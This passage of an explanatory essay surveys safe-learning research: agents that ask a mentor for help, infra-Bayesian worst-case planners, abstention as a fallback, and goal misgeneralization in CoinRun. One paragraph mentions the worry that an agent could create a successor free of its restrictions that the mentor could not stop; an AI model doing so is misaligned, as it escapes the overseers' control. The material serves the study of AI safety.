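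The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in the ordinary, catastrophe-free setting. The algorithm runs a standard learning method that limits how often the agent's choice differs from the mentor's. Before acting, it also finds the nearest earlier input for which the mentor chose the same action, and asks for help if that input is too far away. The first part limits the number of mistakes and the second limits the cost of each, so the total added risk shrinks as the number of rounds T grows. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

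added risk of catastrophe ≈ T^(−1/(2n+1))

share of rounds with a question ≈ T^(−1/(4n+2))

The table applies these rates to a million rounds.

| Numbers describing the input | Added risk | Share of rounds with a question | Rounds until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 6% | 25% | 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 52% | 72% | 10⁴² |

These are upper bounds, so real problems may be easier. But the bounds provide almost no practical assurance for an agent whose surroundings take even ten numbers to describe.

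Each question requires an available mentor who sees the same input and answers before the agent has to act. The added risk is measured relative to the mentor, so the guarantee offers little protection if the mentor is unsafe. Plaut and colleagues think it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

In that paper the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the approach to agents that also pursue reward, in worlds where an action can permanently close off better futures. Their example is a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which. Caution doesn't help, because the agent has to pick one. A mentor who knows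 the answer solves the problem. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help in an ever smaller share of rounds, even if it never sees the same situation twice.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Plaut and colleagues contrast their result with Vanessa Kosoy's from 2019. Her agent could outperform its mentor, but it needed a finite list of hypotheses that included the true one. Kosoy has since worked on weakening that requirement. In 2020 she and a co-author who writes as Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which each hypothesis can be a set of probability models instead of a single one.

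A warehouse robot may know how its own wheels behave but not where people will walk. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to assign a probability to everything the people might do, and it is false if those probabilities are wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead include every probability model consistent with how the wheels behave, without assuming anything about what the people will do. The robot then plans for the worst model in the set. The hypothesis is true as long as the real world matches some model in the set, so the robot can benefit from a correct but partial description.

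An agent that only recalculates its worst case after each observation can abandon a plan that was best at the outset. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by still counting the reward the agent expected from outcomes that the observation has ruled out.

At least one of the sets must still contain the truth. If a wheel falls off the robot, a hypothesis in which the wheels stay on does not contain the truth, and planning for the worst case within that hypothesis gives no protection.

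Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind, for simple repeated choices. In one test, the agent knew only that one option gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, another did so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change at any time. It always chose the second option, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. It would have done so however often the first option gave more, because an adversary might be using those rewards to lure it into switching. This is the right response if the stated ranges are correct, but the same reasoning would keep the agent choosing the second option even if that option really gave a reward only 10 percent of the time.

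In another test, one option paid off with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, and the agent had to learn which was which. In a risky world, the better-paying option also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a definite probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worst case without assigning one. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for the true world.

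| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The hedge helped a lot when the Bayesian agent's expectations were badly wrong, but when the world was mostly safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times as high as the Bayesian agent's. However, the risky world was one that the infra-Bayesian agent considered possible. Neither agent considered that the trap might be in the option with the lower reward. If it had been there, the hedge would have steered the infra-Bayesian agent towards it, at least until the first loss.

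Aryal and colleagues have not yet extended the agent to decisions with several steps. Theorists are also still working on two other questions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) addresses how much such learners lose while they learn, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses whether the computations are feasible.

### When no default is safe

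The cautious agents all need a fallback, either a mentor or the option of staying put. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can stay put but has no mentor. In each round, the agent either follows a policy that works in familiar conditions or abstains, which always scores zero. Following the policy can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the score changes only gradually as conditions become less familiar.

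Caution is provably necessary here, because an agent that always acts in the first round has an infinite expected loss if inputs can be extreme enough. The proposed algorithm acts only within a certain distance of familiar inputs, where the loss from a mistake is limited, and stops acting in any area where results are bad. For a run of a million rounds, that distance is about 14 units. If the result can worsen by at most 1 per unit, no single mistake within that distance causes a loss much greater than 14.

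However, if every input is very far from what the agent knows, a single trial could lose as much as all the later rounds could gain. Finding out whether acting is worthwhile is then too risky, so the best the agent can do is abstain forever, which is safe but useless.

Abstaining is safe in this model only because Liaw and Plaut assume it is. Without that assumption, the agent again faces the choice between Heaven and Hell. A car that stops whenever it is unsure may stop on a railway crossing, and an unstable aircraft like the X-29 diverges if its controller stops acting. In such cases, an agent that returns to its default in unfamiliar conditions can do worse than one that carries on as usual.

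Inverse reward design has a subtler version of this problem. A worst-case planner has to score each path relative to a reference point, because adding a constant to every score under one set of weights can change which path has the best worst case. One natural choice is to give the starting position a score of zero under every set of weights, so that the robot stays where it is if every path looks risky. But then no reward in the robot's set can represent staying as harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results in their experiments by comparing paths with the robot's average behaviour in training, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training map. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

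A mentor is a more flexible default, but not always safe. Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem does not cover events that a mentor causes, and they note that a mentor has to take over in whatever situation the agent has already created. A mentor who would never have entered a dangerous situation may not know how to get out of it. They also worry that the agent could create a successor without the same restrictions, which the mentor might be unable to stop.

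For many everyday computer tasks, stopping seems to be a good default. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models as agents, with instructions to quit when they lacked confidence. On a scale from 0 to 3, the instructions raised safety by an average of 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The result depends on tasks in which quitting early does little harm, so it would not carry over to an agent halfway through surgery.

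### Failing to notice

An agent can fall back on a safe default only if it notices that it needs one. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. In the standard version of the problem, the coin is always at the far right of the level during training, so an agent can succeed by running right and ignoring the coin. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent runs past it.

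Letting the agent ask for help improved its performance whichever method decided when to ask. But the methods that relied on the agent's internal state prompted it to ask only after it had made mistakes. The researchers investigated why and found signs that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, a level with the coin in a new place would look just like any other. KataGo's estimates of its winning chances gave a similarly late warning.

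This also breaks the distance test that Plaut and colleagues use. If the numbers that describe the input leave out the coin's position, two levels that differ only in that position are at distance zero. Local generalization would then require the same action to be equally good in both, which is false, so the guarantee no longer applies. The agent would not ask for help, because the new level would be at distance zero from one it had already seen.

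Training gave the agent no reason to keep track of the coin, much as Carlson and Doyle's forester had no reason to widen the firebreaks. But the agent also lost the information it needed to recognize that conditions had changed.

One remedy is to train in situations where the intended goal and similar goals call for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines training that minimizes the agent's worst shortfall in reward across a range of situations, which favours situations where pursuing the wrong goal loses a lot of reward. Designers don't need to know the wrong goal in advance, but they do need to be able to train in situations that reveal it, with a reward signal that is reliable there. For a coin in a video game, a level generator that sometimes moves the coin is enough. The lava example would require a training map with lava on it, or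 at least a simulator able to produce something the designer had never thought of.
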